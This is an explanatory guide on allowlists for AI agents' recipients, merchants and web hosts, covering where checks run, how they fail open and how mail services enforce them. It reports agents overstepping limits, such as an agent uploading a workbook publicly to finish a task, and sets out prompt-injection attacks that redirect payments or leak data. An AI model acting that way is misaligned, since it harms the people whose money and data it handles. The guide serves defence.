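# Recipient, Contact and Merchant Allowlists for AI Agents

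## What a limit on counterparties is and where it is enforced

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending email, sharing documents or paying bills, and ordinary software carries them out. A counterparty is any person, company, account or service to which an agent sends a message, data or money. A limit on counterparties sets in advance which ones the agent may deal with. It is usually an allowlist, a list of permitted counterparties, enforced by software that refuses or holds any action involving others. Firewalls, mail filters and company purchasing cards used such lists long before agents existed. With an agent, though, a model fills in the recipient, and text it reads from strangers can change what it does.

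A joinery firm with twelve staff might use an AI agent as its office assistant. The assistant emails delivery dates to customers from the office mailbox, shares drawings with architects from the firm's drive and pays timber merchants from the firm's bank account. Its tools can reach any mailbox and any account that accepts a transfer, but the firm deals with perhaps sixty parties a year. A limit on counterparties restricts the assistant to roughly those sixty.

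### Inside a tool call

The model never sends or pays anything directly. Its output is text, and when it acts, that text takes the form of a tool call: a structured request that names one of the available tools and fills in its fields. The software around the model reads the request and runs the tool. For the timber merchant's invoice the call might look like this:

```
pay_supplier(
    payee_account = "TIMBER-0012-3456",
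    amount        = 1840.00,
    reference     = "Invoice 2291"
)
```

A limit on counterparties is a check on the fields in a tool call that determine who the call reaches. It happens after the model has written the call and before the tool runs. In an email call, those fields are `to`, `cc` and `bcc`. In a file-sharing call, they are the address of the person who gets access, or a setting that opens the file to anyone with the link.

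*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. It found that each controls which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the agent is allowed to use the particular values in a call. If the software checks only the tool's name and the type of each field, an attacker's account number passes, because the field accepts any account number. In a demonstration, LangChain's normal dispatch carried out a fixed call that changed a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the identical call because the operator's set of verified accounts held only `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The audit covers particular versions of the public code, not any checks inside Stripe's remote service, and does not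 rule out a developer adding the missing check to any of the three toolkits.

### The basic rule

An action passes only if every counterparty in it is on the list. If *C(a)* is the set of counterparties in an action *a*, and *L* is the list, the software lets *a* through when *C(a)* ⊆ *L* and otherwise refuses it or holds it for a person to review.

Nylas, which sells an interface that software uses to send email, publishes a recipe that enforces the rule in a few lines of code. The function gathers the addresses in `to`, `cc` and `bcc`, trims and lower-cases each one, takes the part after the last @ sign, and raises an error at the first domain outside the permitted set, which stops the whole message. Dropping only the offending address would be less disruptive but would hide the mistake from whoever has to fix it.

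Most of the difficulty is in getting *C(a)* right. If the code checks `to` but not `bcc`, the agent can send email to an unlisted address through `bcc`. A public link is worse because the call contains no name, and the counterparty is everyone who gets the link. The joinery firm's code would have to treat "anyone with the link" as a counterparty that never belongs on the list.

Unlike an allowlist, a blocklist names forbidden counterparties and lets the rest through. It does very little against a thief who can open a new mailbox in minutes, but it is useful against a known bad party, such as an old supplier account that a fraudster has taken over. Under default deny, software refuses an action unless a rule expressly permits it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that checks each action against written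 rules before it runs. Any matching "deny" rule blocks the action. If only an "allow" rule matches, the action goes ahead. If neither matches, the operator's chosen default applies, so a default of "allow" lets through a new address or tool that no rule covers. The default can differ by type of action. In the scheme of *Environment Steering* (2026), a task that authorizes no payee leads to a rule refusing every transfer, while a task that names no web address leaves web visits unrestricted.

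An allowlist is one of several limits on an agent, along with the tools it can use, the maximum amounts and how often it may act. ScopeGate checks the tool first, then the listed values, then the amount, and Nylas suggests starting with a cap of 50 emails an hour. The allowlist restricts who a mistake can affect, while caps on amount and frequency limit its size.

### How an agent reaches the wrong party

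The firm's assistant can go wrong in three ways. It can use a wrong address because the model garbled a supplier's domain or made up a plausible one. It can follow instructions that someone else planted in material it reads (prompt injection). Or, to finish the task, it can overreach and bring in an outside party that nobody mentioned.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes incidents of all three sorts. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of roughly 52 million crypto tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Reports treated this as an error, mainly in the amount, but either a spending cap or a payee list that omitted the stranger would have stopped the transfer. The injection case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker sent Grok's crypto wallet a membership token that raised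 its permissions, then had Grok decode a Morse code message and pass the hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. The overreach happened during training at OpenAI, where an agent uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting service after its collaborators could not open the local file. The upload produced a public download link, although the task had called for local files. No attacker was involved, and the agent used the address it intended.

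These failures are very different to diagnose, but in each case the software refuses the call solely because the value in the recipient field is not on the list. *NOMOS* (2026) traces one attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated injections. The user asks the agent to pay a December bill. The bill file contains a message signed "Emma Johnson" that asks for a transfer to another account first, and the agent attempts that transfer. A gate blocks the call because the user never named that recipient and the account's records do not contain it. A gate is code outside the model that inspects a proposed action and allows, refuses or holds it. In a variant of the attack, the agent builds a transfer of $0 with the user's private payment data in the subject line. The gate refuses this too, without reading the subject line.

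OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security foundation's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, defines the risk similarly, as damaging actions that follow from bad model output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Mellafe Zuvic extends the argument to a model with a backdoor hidden in its weights. Nobody can yet reliably detect such a backdoor, but the payout call it triggers is refused just like one triggered by an injection. OWASP (2026) ranks Excessive Agency third, up from sixth. Michael Bargury, of the agent-security company Zenity, said the resulting job is "to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

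A check on the recipient alone ignores the cause, so it would have passed the payment if the agent in the $0 case had put the same private data in the subject line of a payment to a permitted supplier. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) concede in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that fixed rules in general can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but cannot stop it from oversharing with an approved one.

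### Where the check can run

A tool call passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the outside world, and the firm can check the call against the list at almost any of them. The place where the check runs is called the enforcement point.

| Enforcement point | What the check has to work with | Who can edit the list | How the agent could act without passing it | If the check itself fails |
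|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | Everything the model reads, including planted text | Whoever writes the instructions | By not following the sentence | No error appears and the action goes ahead |
| A check in the application | The whole call, plus the user's request or the email thread if the developer supplies them | The developers, and the agent too if it can write to the file or database that holds the list | Through another way out, such as a shell command or a second mail tool | Depends on the code: a crash may stop the call or let it through |
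| A gateway between agent and tools | The tool name and fields of each call; a simple network proxy gets only the destination | Whoever administers the gateway | Through a tool or connection that does not go via the gateway | If the gateway is the only way out, everything stops; if the software falls back to a direct connection, nothing gets checked |
| The mail service or card issuer | For mail, the recipients and the message; for cards, the merchant, its category and the amount, without the conversation behind them | The mail administrator, or whoever controls the card account | With another mailbox, another card or a bank transfer | The provider's preset response applies |
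| The payment network | The authorization (the request to approve a charge) and, in some schemes, a mandate, the user's signed statement of what the agent may buy | The user who signs the mandate, within the network's rules | By paying outside that network | The fallback rules of the network or issuer decide, and they may approve |

Checks lower in the table are generally harder to bypass but have less information. Code inside the firm's application can compare a reply's recipients with the thread it answers. The card issuer knows the merchant and the amount but cannot tell whether anyone asked for the purchase.

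An agent can get around a check simply by using a different tool. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, limiting the agent's web-fetching tool to approved domains does not stop it from reaching other addresses if it can also run shell commands, since it can use a program such as `curl`. The firm's assistant would have the same problem if its `send_email` tool were checked but it also had an unchecked web browser logged in to the same mailbox. Mellafe Zuvic's decision code can run inside the application, in a small proxy beside it or in a central gateway. It offers the same protection in each place, provided that every call with an outside effect passes through it.

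OWASP recommends putting authorization in the downstream systems, such as the mail server or the database, so that every request is checked whatever software produced it. This is good advice where those systems have such a control, but Nylas's interface stores no recipient policy for a mailbox, and Nylas says mail providers' own administrator rules are hard to apply to a single agent. The joinery firm would probably check email in its own code, while the card issuer's merchant controls could also check its card payments. Speed matters little in choosing where to enforce the limit, because FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond in tests on customer-service tasks, far less than a model takes to reply.

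A check fails closed if a fault in it blocks the action, and fails open if the action goes ahead. This is the last column of the table, and it gets the least attention, though a check that fails open can leave the limit unenforced. Claude Code lets users attach a "hook", a script of their own that runs before each tool call and can veto it. Anthropic's page on hooks explains that a script vetoes a call by exiting with code 2. On most events, the call goes ahead if the script exits with code 1 (the usual Unix signal for failure), crashes or exceeds its time limit. A mistyped file path has the same effect, so a firm could believe for months that it was enforcing a recipient list when the script had never run. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure: "block"` to block the call in these cases. Anthropic suggests testing this by deliberately leaving the script missing and checking whether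 the call stops.

ScopeGate turns every error into a refusal, but an early prototype still let an invalid amount through. It refused only amounts larger than the ceiling, and NaN ("not a number") is neither larger nor smaller than any value, so it passed. The repaired version accepts an amount only after confirming that it is within range. Recipient checks likewise need to confirm that an address is on the list, because finding nothing wrong with an address doesn't show that it is allowed.

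### Why an instruction is only a request

The easiest place to enforce the limit is in the assistant's instructions, with a line such as "Only email our own staff and the customers in the contact list." This works well with some models. In the tests for *ClawSafety* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to send data to any address missing from the workspace's contact list, and no claimed authority, urgency or planted instruction changed that. *ClawSafety* also warns that such boundaries are "not universal across models". A firm that relies on this behaviour depends on one version of one model, and may lose the protection with the next update.

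*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how often models break a list that exists only in the prompt. The list held permitted tools instead of recipients, but the same principle applies. Uppala wrote 200 tasks in which the most obviously suitable tool was forbidden, and ran them on three models. With no guidance, the models picked a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and told the models to use nothing else, the rate fell to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model could see them, the rate was necessarily zero.

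Those percentages are weak evidence about a current assistant, because two of the models are small and old, and the set-up forced the model to pick a tool every time, so it could not decline. When Haiku was free not to call a tool, it made no call in 99% of a separate set of 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Some of the violations came on tasks that claimed special authority ("I'm the CFO"), where Haiku broke the written list 22% of the time. A prompt puts the list in the same stream of text as the claim, and the model's output depends on both. Palumbo and colleagues found a more extreme case with GPT-4.1-mini. Despite an explicit instruction not to leak data, it emailed top-secret plans in all five trials to an attacker who presented the request as a compliance audit.

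A gate's decision does not depend on how persuasive the text was. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission rules in Claude Code are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", so written instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the software permits. Including the list in the prompt is still useful because an assistant that has it should run into fewer refusals and waste less of the firm's time, provided that the gate is there for when the instruction fails.

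### Using the list and editing it

A gate is only as secure as its list. Suppose the firm's rule is that the assistant may email anyone in the contact book, and the assistant also has a tool for adding contacts. An injected instruction can then make the assistant add the attacker as a contact and email them, and both calls comply with the rule. The supplier ledger has the same weakness if the assistant can update suppliers' bank details, which is a natural task for an office assistant because suppliers change banks and announce it by email. The call in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, which replaced a payout account, was an edit of this kind.

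The agent may use the list but must not be able to change it. Tran and colleagues place the rules in a control plane, a separate system inside the company that sends rules to the enforcement points and that agents cannot reach. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover a policy that permits actions that could compromise the monitor, such as changes to the policy itself. Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach can be awkward in practice because an agent often works in the same place that holds its rules. Claude Code saves some approvals as rules in a `.claude` folder inside the user's project, where the agent is also editing files. Anthropic therefore treats that folder as a protected path, and the software does not automatically approve writes there unless the user has chosen a mode that bypasses permissions. A separate sandbox program from Anthropic blocks writes to several configuration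 files by default, including `.mcp.json`, which sets up the agent's connections to outside tools. At the joinery firm, the owner changes payees under a login that the assistant does not have.

Researchers disagree about how far the separation must go. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even if it is drafted offline, and that the policy must stay fixed throughout a conversation, because otherwise an injection that can corrupt the call can also corrupt the list the software checks it against. Palumbo and colleagues are less strict and let a language model translate written policy into formal rules. They acknowledge that the translation carries no guarantee, so they require validation that each requirement has a rule and each rule has a requirement before the rules take effect. For a list of payees, the less strict position seems workable, provided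 that the drafting model reads only the firm's own records and a person reviews the result. Sixty names and account numbers don't take long to check. A model that rebuilt the list every night from incoming mail, without review, would let in the strangers the list is meant to keep out.

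## Email and messages: internal domains and approved contacts

Email is harder to check than a bank transfer because a message can have dozens of recipients, some hidden from the rest, while a transfer has one payee. Suppose the joinery firm lets its assistant email staff only, and the owner asks it to reply to everyone on a thread about a staircase. Besides the owner, the thread includes eleven colleagues with addresses at `joinery.example` and Petra, an architect at `northlight.example`, whom someone copied in three messages ago. The reply includes the firm's costs and margin.

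The check starts by collecting the recipients' addresses. To, Cc and Bcc are fields of the message, but mail servers deliver to the addresses in a separate list called the envelope, which the sending program transmits before the message. Bcc addresses usually remain only in the envelope, because the software removes the Bcc field to hide it from other recipients. A check in the firm's own application uses the three fields. A check at the mail service can also compare the envelope, which catches an address that appears in none of the three fields.

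A recipient may arrive as `"Ben Hart" <Ben@Joinery.example>`. Only the address in angle brackets determines where the message goes. The name in front is free text, and an attacker can write a colleague's address there, so the code discards the name. It also removes stray spaces and converts the address to lowercase. If the address is for a group, such as `workshop@joinery.example`, the code replaces it with the members' addresses.

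```
queue  = to + cc + bcc + envelope
seen   = {}
people = {}

while queue is not empty:
    a = normalise(queue.pop())      # drop display name, trim, lower-case
    if a in seen: continue
    add a to seen
    if is_group(a):
        queue += members(a)         # a failed lookup refuses the message
    else:
        add a to people

outside = [p in people where p not in allowed_addresses
                       and domain(p) not in allowed_domains]

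if people is empty or outside is not empty:
    refuse the whole message and report outside
else:
    send
```

The `seen` set keeps the loop from running forever when two groups contain each other. For the staircase reply, the loop ends with twelve people, and `outside` holds Petra's address. The software refuses the message, so the eleven colleagues don't get the figures until someone resends it without her. The assistant can do that itself if the refusal names the address that failed. The refusal is right here because Petra shouldn't see the margin, but the software doesn't check the body, so it would also block a harmless message to the same people about delivery dates.

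### How wide to make the list

If the firm had put its architects on the list, Petra would have received the margin. A narrower list prevents more of these mistakes but also blocks more ordinary work. The table compares five lists the firm could use.

| List | Who it admits | What the assistant can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed recipient | The owner | Anything beyond reports and alerts; staff must pass on whatever customers need to know |
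| The person who wrote in | Whoever sent the message that the assistant is answering | Start a conversation, chase a late supplier or copy in a colleague |
| Named contacts | About sixty customers, architects and suppliers, each by full address | Answer a new enquiry, or write to a supplier's new clerk, until someone adds them |
| The firm's own domain | Twelve staff, plus the firm's shared mailboxes and groups | Write to any customer or supplier |
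| All known customers, by domain | Everyone with an address at each customer's company | Write to new prospects, or to suppliers unless the list includes them |

If an agent only emails its owner, the developer can leave the recipient field out of the tool and have code fill in the owner's address, so an injection can't change it. Maester's *MT.1116*, an automated security test for Microsoft's services, applies a similar idea to agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. It reports a high-severity problem if AI-generated content can influence the recipient, subject or body of an agent's emails. The remedy is to use a fixed list of recipients, or to remove the email tool if the agent has no business need to send email.

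A rule that the agent may reply only to the person who wrote in suits a support mailbox. In Nylas's version, the code fetches the message being answered, takes the recipients from its From and Reply-To fields, and lets the agent write only the body, so text planted in the message can't add a third party. But the sender controls both fields, so the rule permits replies to anyone who emails the firm. A stranger could ask which customers will be away while the firm fits their stairs, and if the agent answered, the answer would go to a permitted address. The rule is therefore safest when the agent has access only to information that a stranger may know.

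Nylas claims that most production agents need to reach only one or two domains, "your own and the customer's". It gives no data, and the claim fits an agent that serves a single corporate client much better than one that works for a joinery firm with sixty contacts. Nylas concedes that a fixed list blocks valid messages if the agent's job is to email any prospect. For those agents, it suggests dropping the recipient block, keeping the volume caps and having a person approve first contact with a new domain.

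The firm can recover some of the lost work by splitting the job. One assistant could answer enquiries from whoever writes in, without access to the ledger or the customer files. Another could handle supplier mail from a list of named contacts. Each list then has to fit only one kind of work, and strangers can write only to the assistant without access to those records.

### What mail and chat services enforce

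The firm can use existing tools for part of the check. AWS's *Identity and access management in Amazon SES* describes recipient conditions for Simple Email Service, Amazon's system for sending email from software. In April 2026, Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* announced that the company's mail rules, which had covered only incoming messages, now also apply to messages that agents send from mailboxes Nylas hosts. AgentMail's *How do I set up allowlists and blocklists?* covers a similar mailbox service, and Sluice's *Recipient Rules* covers a filter that inspects agents' outgoing email. PraisonAI, a toolkit for building agents, has a "send policy" for chat services such as Slack and Telegram.

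| Service | What it compares | Whom the agent can reach before anyone sets a rule | What happens to a refused message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SES (AWS) | To, Cc and Bcc addresses against patterns such as `*@example.com` | Anyone, for a user with ordinary sending rights on an account that has left Amazon's sandbox for new accounts | AWS rejects the request |
| Nylas | Address, domain or top-level domain of any To, Cc, Bcc or envelope recipient; also whether the message is new or a reply | Anyone | Error 403, and Nylas stores no sent copy |
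| AgentMail | Full address or domain | Anyone; an allowlist takes effect with its first entry | Error 403 |
| Sluice | Address or domain, with separate settings for To, Cc and Bcc; number of recipients in each field | Anyone; the filter is off by default | Sluice rates it red and blocks it |
| PraisonAI | Exact name of the channel or other target | Any channel | The agent gets a refusal text |

All of these services allow any recipient until an operator writes a rule. AWS's sample policy uses a condition called `ForAllValues`, which allows a message only if all its recipients match `*@example.com`. *AWS SESで送信先をIAMで制限する方法*, a Japanese tutorial on restricting recipients so that test systems don't email real people by accident, instead uses `ForAnyValue`, which allows a message if even one recipient matches. Under that condition, the staircase reply would go out to Petra because her eleven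 neighbours in the Cc line match. The two conditions give the same result for a message to one person, so a developer who tests with one address at a time won't notice the difference.

Nylas's rules have the same problem. A condition such as `is` or `in_list` matches if any recipient matches. This works for a blocklist, where one forbidden address should stop the message, but an allowlist needs a rule that matches when any recipient is *missing* from the list. The `is_not` operator doesn't do this, because according to Nylas's documentation it is true only when no recipient matches the value. *Agent Policies and Rules*, a post on the developer site DEV Community, gives a sample rule called `internal-only-outbound` that blocks a message when the recipient domain is not `company.com`. If that comparison behaves like `is_not`, the rule blocks a message addressed only to outsiders but allows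 the staircase reply. It would also allow a legitimate internal message if an injection had added an outside address in Bcc. The firm could check this by sending a test message to both a colleague and an outside address.

Until it has done so, the safer place for the allowlist is the firm's own code, and Nylas's guide to setting policy for autonomous agents tells readers to keep a list of approved recipients there. Nylas's hosted rules are useful as a blocklist behind that check. Unlike much home-made code, the service blocks the message if a fault prevents it from looking up a list, and it returns error 503 instead of 403 to show that the application can try again later.

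The services' reply settings restrict an agent less than their names suggest, which weakens the attractive compromise of letting it reply freely while restricting new messages. Nylas can classify a message as a reply or a new message, and suggests using this distinction in rules that keep an agent to threads it is already part of. A message counts as a reply if the send request references an earlier message or the message has the usual reply headers. The classification ignores the recipients, so a reply with an added stranger still counts as a reply.

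AgentMail's "reply" lists filter incoming answers to mail that the agent sent earlier. Its send lists cover every outgoing message, including replies, forwards and drafts, so an agent with a send allowlist cannot answer a first-time customer until someone adds that customer. The receive lists help against prompt injection. The service stores mail from unlisted senders under a `blocked` label and doesn't raise the event that normally wakes the agent, so an agent that waits for that event never reads the text. By default, though, replies to the agent's own messages skip the receive lists, so anyone the agent has emailed can write back.

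A firm with several assistants also has to know which of them a rule covers. Nylas's April announcement and its guide for autonomous agents describe outgoing rules as applying to the whole application, but its reference documentation describes them as applying only to the workspace (a group of mailboxes) the operator has attached them to. If the first description is correct, a staff-only rule written for an internal assistant would also restrict the assistant that writes to customers. AgentMail lets operators set lists for one inbox, a "pod" of inboxes or the whole organization. It stops checking once an address matches the inbox's list, so an entry on one inbox's allowlist appears to override an organization-wide block on the same address.

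These lists are easy to edit, which is part of their appeal. According to *Allowlists and Blocklists for Agent Mailboxes*, another DEV Community post, a support person can update Nylas's lists, then in beta, with one scripted request and no rule changes. In Nylas's published examples, an application uses the same API key to send mail and to add list entries, so an agent that can read the key can add its own recipients. AutoGPT's *Agent Mail Lists* documents a ready-made workflow step that adds an address to an AgentMail list. A workflow that combined this step with a sending step would have the same weakness as an assistant that can edit the firm's contact book.

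PraisonAI's chat policy takes a short list of targets, such as `ops-alerts` and `origin`, the conversation the request came from. If the operator sets the default to "deny" and leaves `origin` off the list, the agent cannot answer the person talking to it. When PraisonAI blocks a send, it returns a sentence naming the target and the policy, so the model can choose a permitted channel or ask the user. An error inside the policy code also blocks the send.

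Administrators of ordinary company mail systems, such as Google Workspace and Microsoft Exchange, can also reject mail to outside addresses. This policy should be easier to apply to the assistant if it has its own mailbox, because the administrator can then restrict that mailbox without restricting the staff's.

A mail tool can also be limited to saving drafts, so that whoever presses Send is responsible for the recipients. Nylas recommends a temporary version called a dry run, in which the agent writes complete messages and chooses recipients but the software only records them. Nylas advises at least 14 days of this, with a person auditing the recipients by hand, before an agent goes live. The dry run can expose messages to the wrong person at the right company, which a domain list would miss. The firm can also use the records to measure the list's coverage, the share of legitimate messages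 whose recipients it already permits, before enforcing the list.

### When a permitted address reaches someone else

Even a correct check compares only the address on the message, and the mail may end up elsewhere. If Ben at the joinery firm automatically forwards his work mail to a private account, the assistant's message to him passes as internal and then leaves the firm. Only the mail administrator can prevent this, by turning off automatic forwarding. The contact book may also hold Ben's private address because he once wrote from it. ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, from Guernsey's data protection regulator, attributes several breaches that quarter to people who used personal accounts for work information. The regulator objects that the organization doesn't control such accounts, so its security policies don't apply to them.

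Groups cause similar trouble when the check doesn't expand them. A domain rule passes `workshop@joinery.example`, an address at the firm's own domain, even if a subcontractor joined the group last year. Nylas's documentation describes matching on a message's addresses and doesn't mention group membership. The firm's application can expand the firm's groups from its directory but can't expand a customer's, so a message to `projects@northlight.example` goes to everyone the architects have put on that list.

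Chat allowlists usually approve whole channels. PraisonAI compares the name of the target, so `slack:#ops` lets the agent message everyone in that channel, including a guest from another company invited after the operator wrote the policy. `origin` has the same weakness if the question came from a shared channel. Developers can replace PraisonAI's standard policy with their own code, which could look up the channel's members and refuse if any of them is a guest, much like expanding a group in email.

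If a supplier's clerk has two addresses and the allowlist holds only one, the software refuses mail to the other, and the firm loses a little work. If a blocklist omits an alias, the software lets the message through. Sluice's example permits the whole domain `acmecorp.com` but blocks `ceo@acmecorp.com`, so the agent can still write to the chief executive if she also receives mail at that domain under her own name.

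Capital letters can also cause needless refusals. AWS's pattern matching is case-sensitive, so mail to `Petra@Example.com` fails against `*@example.com` unless the application converts addresses to lower case first. Some mail systems deliver `anna+invoices@` to the same mailbox as `anna@`, but on others the two addresses can belong to different people. A cautious firm therefore strips tags such as `+invoices` before comparison only for domains it runs itself.

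If an attacker registers a look-alike domain such as `north1ight.example`, with a digit in place of the letter l, an exact comparison rejects it because the strings differ. A looser test, such as whether an address ends in `joinery.example`, also accepts `ben@cheapjoinery.example`. Nylas's `contains` operator can have the same problem, while AWS's pattern avoids it by including the @ sign. A look-alike can still get onto the list if a person misreads it and adds it by hand, and from then on the check treats it as a trusted contact.

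Domain lists work worst for free-mail domains, which a firm with private customers can hardly avoid. Many homeowners who order a staircase will write from Gmail. If the firm lists `gmail.com` to reach them, it also approves anyone who can open a free account, including an attacker who needs an address to receive the data. The firm has to list these customers by full address instead. In Nylas's system, a list holds either domains or full addresses, so the firm would need two lists.

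### How often messages go to the wrong person

People misaddress messages too. Ireland's Data Protection Commission counted 6,521 breach notifications in its *Annual Report 2025*, half of them because someone had sent correspondence, which includes more than email, to the wrong recipient. The Australian privacy commissioner's *Latest notifiable data breach statistics for January to June 2025* reported 532 notifications, 193 of them caused by human error. Emails to the wrong recipient made up 44% of those human errors, according to a law firm's summary of the official dashboard, Sparke Helmore's *OAIC's Notifiable Data Breaches statistic dashboard*. That is about 85 breaches, or one in six of all notifications. Chubb Bulleid's *ICO Statistics on Data Security Incidents* reports a similar British proportion for early 2024, 18% of 2,970 incidents. In Guernsey, misdirected emails were again the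 most common type of breach, according to ODPA's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026*.

Those are shares of reported breaches, so they don't give the chance that any one email goes astray. OVIC's *Case Study* on email errors, from the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria, gives a closer estimate. It describes a large government organization that sends over 1.2 million emails a year and reported sending 32 to the wrong address or recipient in 2024–25, or about one in 37,500. At that rate, the joinery firm, sending fifty emails a day, would make one such mistake roughly every three years. The true rate is surely higher, because the figure leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported.

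In OVIC's case, messages went to the wrong address because staff copied an address from the wrong case file when several were open, accepted an autofill suggestion without looking, used their own address books instead of the main database, or relied on outdated records. Most of the wrong addresses probably belonged to people the organization dealt with, so a list of all known customers would have allowed the messages. An agent that takes an address from the wrong customer record makes the same error. OVIC suggests software that looks for mismatches, such as a recipient who is not the person named in the body. This would catch some of the errors that a list misses, but the software would have to read the message.

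An allowlist also lets through a message that puts every customer in Cc instead of Bcc, because all the recipients are permitted. Each customer can then see the others' addresses. In one quarter of 2019, the OAIC, Australia's national privacy regulator, received five notifications of this mistake and 29 of emails sent to the wrong recipient. But the Cc mistakes affected an average of 601 people each, compared with 15 for the wrong-recipient emails. Sluice addresses this by limiting the number of recipients in each field, although exceeding the limit produces an orange rating, one step below the red for an unlisted address.

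The best-documented case of an agent messaging the wrong people gives no total from which to calculate a rate. Bloomberg's *OpenClaw User Says AI Went Rogue, Highlighting Risks of Agents* (2026) reports on Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina who began using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, at the end of January. It sent him a news digest each morning without trouble. After he gave it access to iMessage, Boyd says, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts. The report relies on his account and gives no technical cause. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Bloomberg that the tool and its security were unfinished and that the main breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines.

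A list of named recipients written specifically for the agent would have stopped the messages to Boyd's random contacts. A rule that allowed everyone in his address book would have let them all through. Boyd and his wife would have been on almost any list, so stopping the 500 messages to them required a limit on the number of messages. Nylas's suggested starting limit of 50 an hour and 200 a day would have stopped the agent after the first 50.

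## Files, calendars and web addresses: limits on where data may go

Email has recipient fields to check, but some of the assistant's other tools can pass data to an outsider with no address anywhere in the call. In March, at the owner's request, the assistant shared the staircase project folder with Petra. In April it saves the cost sheet there, because the sheet belongs to the project. The call names only a file and a folder, so a check that looks for addresses finds none, and Petra can now read the firm's margin.

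In a call like this, the counterparties are the people who can read the place the agent writes to. The software must look them up before comparing them with the allowlist, and must refuse the call if the lookup fails. The table shows how this applies to the assistant's other tools.

| Tool | What identifies the counterparty | Who can receive the data | List that should govern it |
|---|---|---|---|
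| Share a file | The address or group in the permission, or an "anyone with the link" setting | That person, the group's members, or anyone who gets the link | Named contacts, with public links always refused |
| Save or move a file | The destination folder | Everyone with access to the folder, now or later | Folders approved for that kind of file |
| Create a calendar event | The guest list and the chosen calendar | The guests, and anyone who can view the calendar | Named contacts |
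| Change a calendar event | The event's identifier | Every existing guest | Named contacts, after looking up the guests |
| Comment on a document | The document's identifier, and anyone the comment mentions | Everyone who can open the document | Named contacts, after looking up who has access |
| Submit a web form | The address the form posts to, often with a form number | The form's owner, and anyone who gets an emailed copy | Individual approved forms |
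| Fetch a web page | The host, such as `weather.example` | Whoever runs the host | Approved hosts |
| Upload to an online service | The host, and the account that the login or key opens | The account's owner, and anyone the owner shares with | Approved accounts |
| Answer in a chat window | The host of any image or link in the answer | Whoever runs that host | Approved hosts |

Chat answers are in the table because an answer can contain an image, and many chat windows fetch images from their hosts as soon as they display the answer, without a click.

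Sharing a folder also has longer-lasting effects than sending an email, because recipients can see whatever anyone saves there later.

### How a web-address allowlist works

Fetching a web page also sends data. A request for `https://weather.example/forecast?town=Leeds` gives the word "Leeds" to whoever runs the site, and an agent could put a customer's phone number in the same place. Adding a site to the list of sites an agent may read therefore also lets the agent send data to that site's operator.

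The check runs before each request:

```
address = requested_url
repeat at most 5 times:
    u = parse(address)
    if u.scheme != "https" or u.host not in allowed_hosts:
        refuse
    response = fetch(address, follow_redirects = no)
    if response is not a redirect:
        return response
    address = absolute(response.location)
refuse
```

The code first separates the host from the rest of the address and compares the whole host with the list. As with email domains, a looser match is unsafe because it could accept `https://weather.example.stranger.example/`, which belongs to whoever owns `stranger.example`. The code then fetches the page with automatic redirects turned off. A listed site can redirect the request to another address, and most web software follows redirects silently, so the code puts each new address through the same check.

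Wildcards make the list shorter but weaker. An entry such as `*.example.com` admits every subdomain. Some hosting companies give each customer a subdomain, so a wildcard entry for such a company's domain admits every customer's site.

A host list works well for an assistant that needs the weather, two suppliers' catalogues and a courier's tracking page, but badly for open-ended research. If the owner asks for quotes from new ironmongers, none of the useful sites will be on the list.

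### One domain, many customers

The firm lists `bigfiles.example`, a file-hosting service, because several architects deliver drawings through it. But anyone can open an account there, and listing the host approves every account on it. If a planted instruction gets the assistant to upload the customer ledger to a stranger's account, the upload goes ahead. Online forms, shared spreadsheets, code repositories and chat services have the same weakness, as does `gmail.com` on a list of email domains.

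The best measurement of how web allowlists fail comes from a different use of them, Content Security Policy (CSP), which lets a website tell visitors' browsers which hosts they may load scripts from. This is meant to stop scripts that an attacker inserts into a page from running. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues extracted 26,011 distinct policies from a Google search index of about 106 billion pages. They then searched the index for hosts that can return scripts an attacker partly controls, and counted how many policies listed such a host.

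Attackers could bypass 94.72% of the policies, in many cases because of settings that disabled the protection regardless of which hosts were listed. The lists themselves included at least one unsafe domain in 75.81% of policies, and in 41.65% of the 2,437 policies without the most obvious mistakes. The unsafe entries were mostly popular hosts that a careful developer would have thought harmless. Of the 15 hosts that developers listed most often, 12 allowed a full bypass and two more allowed one in combination with another common setting.

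The researchers could bypass longer lists more often. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and they could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length, while very short lists were still quite safe.

The study's percentages don't apply to agents because it concerns scripts. An agent's list is worse off in one respect, because a host in the study was unsafe only if it had a particular feature, whereas file-hosting services are designed to accept data into any customer's account. The finding about length probably does apply, since every entry adds another company's features and customers, which the firm can't inspect.

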